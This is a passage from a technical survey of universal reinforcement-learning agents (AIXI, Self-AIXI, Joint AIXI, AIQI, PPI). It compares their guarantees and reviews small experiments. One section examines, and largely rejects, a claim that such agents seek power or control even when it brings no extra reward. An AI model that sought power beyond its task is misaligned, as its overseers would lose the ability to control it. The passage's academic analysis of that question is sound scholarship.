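Meulemans and colleagues concede that a full planner with a joint mixture behaves exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain its environment has percept probabilities ρ(e | h a). The joint agent arrives at those probabilities differently, which affects its behaviour if it uses its uncertainty in some other way, for example by sampling a hypothesis to explore.

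### When actions interfere with learning about percepts

AIXI can learn an environment under any sequence of actions, because it takes the actions as given. A joint mixture must also predict the actions, and this can spoil its predictions of percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study this problem in Joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the sequence of actions and percepts and then plans fully. Joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the class may not include the true sequence. They therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

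In their example environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the reward equals the action. They show that for some sequences of actions, the joint mixture never settles on this rule, and the probability it gives to the correct reward keeps dropping clearly below 1. AIXI's mixture environment would learn the rule from the same sequences, because the true environment keeps its weight whatever the actions are.

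The problem is that some candidates may stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the joint mixture learn every deterministic computable environment, including the one in the example, whatever the actions. The original mixture's lasting error in the example must therefore be probability assigned to the sequence ending, since probability assigned to a wrong reward would remain after rescaling. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open problem.

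These results don't show that Joint AIXI behaves badly, because no program can produce the harmful action sequences and Joint AIXI may never produce them either. A version that compares only single actions would also rely on predictions of its own actions, which have no useful guarantee on an adversarial sequence. A reflective oracle avoids the worst case by ensuring that the hypothesis class can include the agent's policy. With a grain of truth, the joint mixture's forecasts of both actions and percepts converge along the agent's own histories.

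Wyeth and Hutter also mention a compromise, which is to extract an environment from each joint candidate and update the weights only on percepts. The resulting mixture dominates AIXI's mixture environment, so it can learn whatever AIXI's can, and it still includes candidates in which the agent's action is evidence about the world. They do not analyse an agent that uses this mixture.

### Self-prediction as empowerment

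Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, keep Self-AIXI's two mixtures but reinterpret its learning. They argue that an agent that improves its self-model also maximises its control over the future, and that universal agents therefore seek power even when power brings no extra reward.

They begin by turning the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

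q(a | h) = exp Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) / Σ_b exp Q(ζ, ξ | h, b)

The action with the highest Q-value also has the highest probability, so an agent that takes the most probable action behaves as before. But an agent that samples from q would play R only 58% of the time with Q-values of 0.735 for R and 0.4 for L. With two actions, neither could have a probability above 73%, because Q-values lie between 0 and 1.

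The next step uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what happens. It is defined as the largest possible mutual information I between the next k actions and their outcome. In the two-step task, if the first action is L, the second makes no difference, so empowerment over that step is zero. After R, the second action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0, so empowerment is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

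Calculating I requires knowing how well one can infer the actions from the outcome. Variational empowerment replaces this inference with an approximation. Hayashi and Takahashi identify the exact distribution with the optimal policy π∗ and the approximation with the self-model ζ, which gives

variational empowerment = I − (expected KL divergence of ζ from π∗, summed over k steps)

They then reason that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, so the divergence goes to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum. The same quantity appears with the opposite sign in the free energy that agents minimise in active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience. They conclude from this that AIXI's planning includes curiosity.

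The formula doesn't support the conclusion about power. Reducing the divergence brings variational empowerment closer to I without changing I. An agent can have a perfect self-model even when its actions control nothing. To seek power for its own sake, the agent would have to prefer actions that lead to a higher I, and Self-AIXI's choice rule doesn't make it do so.

The identification also has two problems. The exact distribution in the definition of empowerment is used to infer past actions from their outcome, whereas a policy chooses actions before the outcome is known. Hayashi and Takahashi also define the history as including the actions. Taken literally, this makes the inference trivial and gives every situation with the same number of available actions the same empowerment.

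The claim that the divergence vanishes goes beyond what Catt and colleagues proved. Their theorem shows convergence of values, not policies, and it requires the off-policy condition. In the trap, where that condition fails, the agent keeps choosing the branch in which its second action controls nothing.

Hayashi and Takahashi also add a term to the choice rule:

argmaxₐ { Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) − λ · ln[ π∗(a | h) / ζ(a | h) ] }

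Setting λ = 0 gives back the original rule. With any other value, the agent has to know the optimal policy π∗, which Self-AIXI is supposed to learn without a search. The main text also takes λ to be positive, which can push the agent away from the better action. For example, if π∗ plays R with probability 0.9 and the self-model predicts R with probability 0.5, then with λ = 1 the added term is −0.59 for R and +1.61 for L. Part of the appendix takes λ to be negative, which would push the agent towards π∗ as intended.

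For Self-AIXI as originally defined, only the softmax ranking and the conditional convergence result of 2023 remain. Self-AIXI may still seek power as a means to reward, but only if its self-model predicts that it will use that power well. By contrast, Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that an agent with an explicit empowerment bonus would prefer a region with more control to an otherwise equal one with less. They give no experiments with such an agent.

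The table compares the designs that have a guarantee of their own. "One-step" means that the agent compares only its next actions.

| Agent | What it learns | Search | Environment model | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Mixture over environments | Full | Yes | Optimal in its mixture environment from the start | None beyond its class and prior |
| Self-AIXI (2023) | Separate mixtures over environments and policies | One-step | Yes | Value in ξ approaches AIXI's in expectation | M contains μ; P contains π_S; sensible off-policy |
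| Self-AIXI with random exploration | Separate mixtures over environments and policies | One-step | Yes | Strongly asymptotically ε-optimal | M contains μ; P contains the exploring policy; small fixed τ |
| AIQI | Mixtures over return-predictors | One-step, without simulation | No explicit model | Strongly asymptotically ε-optimal | Each class contains the true return distribution under AIQI's policy; small fixed τ; large enough H, M and N |
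| Joint AIXI, rescaled | One universal mixture over actions and percepts | Full | Yes, taken from the joint mixture | Percept predictions become correct | Deterministic computable environment |
| Joint planner with a grain of truth | One mixture over universes | Full | Yes, taken from the joint mixture | Forecasts converge on its own histories | Mixture dominates the true universe and gives every history positive probability |
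| Joint one-step agent | One mixture over universes | One-step | Yes, taken from the joint mixture | Forecasts converge on its own histories; value approaches the full planner's under further conditions | As for the joint planner; for value, also an off-policy condition and further dominance conditions |

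## Experiments with computable approximations

No program can run Self-AIXI exactly, so experiments can test only approximations. Catt and colleagues included the first such test in an appendix to their 2023 paper. A learned self-model helped on three of five small tasks, but the program still plans by tree search, so the test doesn't show whether an agent needs to plan.

### A self-model inside a tree search

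Catt and colleagues compared two versions of MC-AIXI, Veness and colleagues' approximation of AIXI. Both versions learn a model of the environment by context tree weighting and estimate action values by Monte Carlo tree search with 500 simulations per step. In the rollout that finishes each simulation, the baseline picks actions uniformly at random. MC-Self-AIXI instead draws them from a second context tree model, which learns to predict the agent's own actions.

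Each agent ran once on each task for 10,000 steps. At step t it acted at random with probability 0.2 × 0.999^t, or about 200 random actions per run. The first two columns of scores show the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps. For comparison, the last two columns give the near-optimal scores that Veness and colleagues reported for MC-AIXI in 2010 and the resources used to reach them.

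| Task | Random rollouts (MC-AIXI) | Self-model rollouts (MC-Self-AIXI) | MC-AIXI in 2010 | Steps of experience and simulations per step in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 and 250 |
| Biased Rock Paper Scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 10,000 and 5,000 |
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 2,500 and 500 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 25,000 and 25,000 |
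| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 and 500 |

In Cheese Maze, the agent is a mouse that sees only which neighbouring cells are walls, so different places can look the same. The reward is −10 for bumping into a wall, −1 for moving to a free cell, and 10 for finding the cheese. A mouse that wandered through free cells without ever finding the cheese would average −1.0, which is the baseline's score. A mouse that avoids the walls and finds the cheese every k moves averages 11/k − 1, so a score of 1.08 corresponds to finding it about every 5.3 moves.

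In 4×4 Grid, the agent sees nothing useful. It earns 1 for reaching the bottom right corner, and the environment then moves it to a random other cell. MC-Self-AIXI reached the corner about every four moves. An agent moving at random would reach it about once in 49 moves and average a reward of 0.02 per move, so the baseline did little or no better than chance.

The 2023 Kuhn Poker scores are too high. In this three-card game, the agent can average at most 1/18, or about 0.06, per round against the opponent that Veness and colleagues used. Their program adds a constant to the rewards to avoid negative numbers, and the scores probably still include a constant of 2. If so, the agents actually averaged −0.02 and −0.07.

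A learned rollout policy can help because random rollouts rarely find a distant reward. If the cheese is five particular moves away, a random rollout makes those moves with probability 1/1,024, and 500 random rollouts are more likely than not to all miss it. If the self-model gives each correct move a probability of 0.8, about a third of the rollouts succeed. The growing search tree reduces this difference by steering simulations towards promising moves. The self-model also has to learn the moves first from actions that the search chose.

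In 2010, Veness and colleagues had already trained a context tree model on the actions chosen by their search and used it instead of a random policy to choose actions in rollouts. This improved performance considerably in Cheese Maze, and they reported similar behaviour in the other tasks. They called these experiments preliminary. The 2023 test therefore adds evidence for a known improvement to tree search.

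### How far to trust the scores

With one run per task, the variation between runs is unknown. The Tiger task shows how large the effect of luck can be. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. A good strategy is to listen until one side has been indicated two more times than the other, then open the door more likely to have the gold. This finds the gold 97% of the time and gives an average reward of about 1.08 per step.

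Even for an agent that always follows this strategy, the average over 2,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 0.22, because a few extra encounters with the tiger change it a lot. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the observed difference of 0.79 is unlikely to come from luck with the doors alone. This calculation leaves out luck in what each agent learned. MC-Self-AIXI's 0.5 is also less than half of what the good strategy earns, although Catt and colleagues describe the agent as "approaching optimal performance" in this task.

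Luck with individual rewards can't explain differences as large as those in Cheese Maze and 4×4 Grid. But an agent that happens to miss the cheese early in one run may never learn where it is, though it might find it in another run. Only repeated runs could show how often each agent gets stuck.

Catt and colleagues say that the baseline can also reach optimal performance with more data and computation. But its failure on Cheese Maze is more likely due to too little exploration than to a lack of either. Veness and colleagues got near-optimal play there with a quarter as many steps and the same number of simulations, but their agent acted at random in about 2,200 of its 2,500 learning steps, compared with about 200 of 10,000 in the 2023 test. The baseline may have seen too little of the maze, in which case more exploration could have closed the gap without a self-model.

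The exploration schedule also doesn't meet the assumptions of either convergence result. The agent in the 2023 theorems never explores, and the 2026 proof requires a fixed exploration rate. In this experiment, the rate falls to about one in 110,000 by the last step.

Giving both agents 500 simulations doesn't give them equal computation either, because MC-Self-AIXI has to predict its rollout actions as well as the percepts. In 4×4 Grid, an action and a percept take two bits each, so the self-model doubles the bits to predict per rollout step. In Cheese Maze, it adds two bits to the percept's nine.

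### AIQI against the AIXI approximation

Kim and Lee tested AIQI, their agent that predicts returns directly. They did not test Self-AIXI, with or without exploration. Their program, AIQI-CTW, makes its predictions with context trees. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on Biased Rock Paper Scissors, Kuhn Poker and 4×4 Grid, with eight runs per experiment.

AIQI-CTW performed better in all three tasks under a limited computing budget. Kim and Lee plot reward against computing time and environment steps but do not give final scores. They add that MC-AIXI-CTW can also reach optimal performance, but with orders of magnitude more computation.

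Several settings favoured AIQI-CTW or make the curves hard to compare:

- AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps and the baseline for 10,000, to keep the running time manageable.
- The baseline had 200 simulations per step in the first two tasks and only 40 in 4×4 Grid, where Veness and colleagues had used 500.
- In Biased Rock Paper Scissors, the baseline's exploration rate was still about 0.95 when its learning period ended at step 5,000, so until then its curve mostly shows random play.

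Kim and Lee also set the period between recorded returns equal to the horizon, although their theorem requires a longer period. They regard the extra length as needed only for the proof.

Noah, a developer, has since reproduced the speed advantage. In *Even better Open-source AIT Software* (2026), he reports that AIQI-CTW runs 5 to 10 times faster than MC-AIXI-CTW in the same software library. That library's version of MC-AIXI-CTW is 70 to 140 times faster than the one in PyAIXI, the code that Kim and Lee used for their baseline and adapted for AIQI-CTW. Absolute computing times therefore depend heavily on the software, but the comparison within one library suggests that the relative advantage is real. It does not show whether AIQI eventually behaves better.

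### Self-prediction without tree search

Nobody appears to have published a program that combines Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures with its one-step choice. The closest later system is Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). PPI is based on the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, but replaces that framework's joint mixture over actions and percepts with a neural sequence model.

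To evaluate an action, PPI samples possible futures from this model, including its own later actions, without building a search tree. It then chooses action a with probability proportional to

p(a | h) · exp(β · Q̂(h, a))

Here p is the model's prediction of the agent's next action, Q̂ is the estimated value, and β controls how strongly the estimates change the prediction. Suppose the model predicts R with probability 0.34 and estimates values of 0.735 for R and 0.4 for L, as in the first round of the two-step task. The agent then plays R with probability 0.42 if β = 1 and 0.94 if β = 10. After collecting a batch of experience, the agent retrains the model on all its data so far, so the model learns to predict the improved choices.

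This resembles Self-AIXI's cycle of improving on a prediction and then learning the improvement. But PPI may hardly ever try an action to which the model assigns a very low probability, because PPI sets no minimum probability for each action. Kim and Lee's proof for Self-AIXI relies on such a minimum.

Weis and colleagues tested PPI on a 100-round repeated prisoner's dilemma. Half the games were against another learning agent and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy that responds to the previous round. The agents had to infer from play which kind of opponent they faced. Over ten random seeds, PPI agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting if they trained only against another learner or received information about their opponent at the start.

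PPI also learned to adapt to an opponent within a single game. After training only against fixed strategies, it quickly approached the best response to each one. An agent can therefore learn useful behaviour from its own predicted actions without tree search, at least in this small game and after pretraining on games between random strategies.

It is unclear how much of this is due to self-prediction. A2C, a standard model-free algorithm that doesn't simulate futures, also learned to cooperate. The main experiments include neither a tree-search agent nor a version of PPI with random later actions, so they can't separate the effect of the self-model from that of the training setup.

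### An experiment to separate self-prediction from search

A clearer test would independently vary whether the agent searches a tree or compares only its next actions, and whether its rollouts use random actions or a self-model. Programs based on context trees already cover three of the four combinations.

| | Random rollouts | Self-model rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
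| One-step comparison | Rollout planner from 2010 | Not yet tested |

The missing combination corresponds to Self-AIXI. Extended Tiger would be a good task for testing it, because the 2010 rollout planner fell far behind tree search there, scoring −0.97 against 3.97. The agent starts in a chair. Listening gives it information only while it is sitting, and it must stand up before it can open a door. Compared with the standard Tiger task, the reward for finding the gold rises to 30, and the penalty for finding the tiger stays at 100.

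Veness and colleagues don't analyse the planner's low score, but random rollouts probably explain it. A randomly chosen door has an expected reward of (30 − 100)/2 = −35, however carefully the agent has listened. The planner therefore undervalues standing up, which, like the first action in the two-step task, is worthwhile only if the right action follows. The score of −0.97 is consistent with this, since an agent that listened forever would get −1.

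The experiment should first give all four agents the correct model of the environment. Any differences would then come from how they choose actions, whereas in the 2023 test the self-model also affected what data the environment model received. A second round could use learned environment models. All agents should have the same computing time. With thirty runs per agent, a standard deviation like the 0.22 in Tiger would give a standard error of about 0.04, not counting differences in learning.

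The one-step agent with a self-model should run both without exploration and with several fixed exploration rates. An untrained context tree predicts all four actions with equal probability, so this agent would start out like the planner with random rollouts. Without exploration, it would probably keep listening and learn to predict more listening. The run without exploration would need enough rollouts to keep sampling errors from making the agent stand up.

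With exploration, the agent would sometimes stand up and choose the better door, and its self-model could learn to predict that choice. If self-prediction can replace search here, the agent's score when evaluated without exploration should rise from about −1 towards 3.97.

The experimenters should also test how well the self-model predicts the agent's behavior after actions the agent would normally reject. At regular intervals, they could copy the agent and its environment, force the copy to take such an action, and compare its next choices with the self-model's predictions. If the agent stayed near −1 despite exploring, this test would show whether it still expected to choose the wrong door after standing up.
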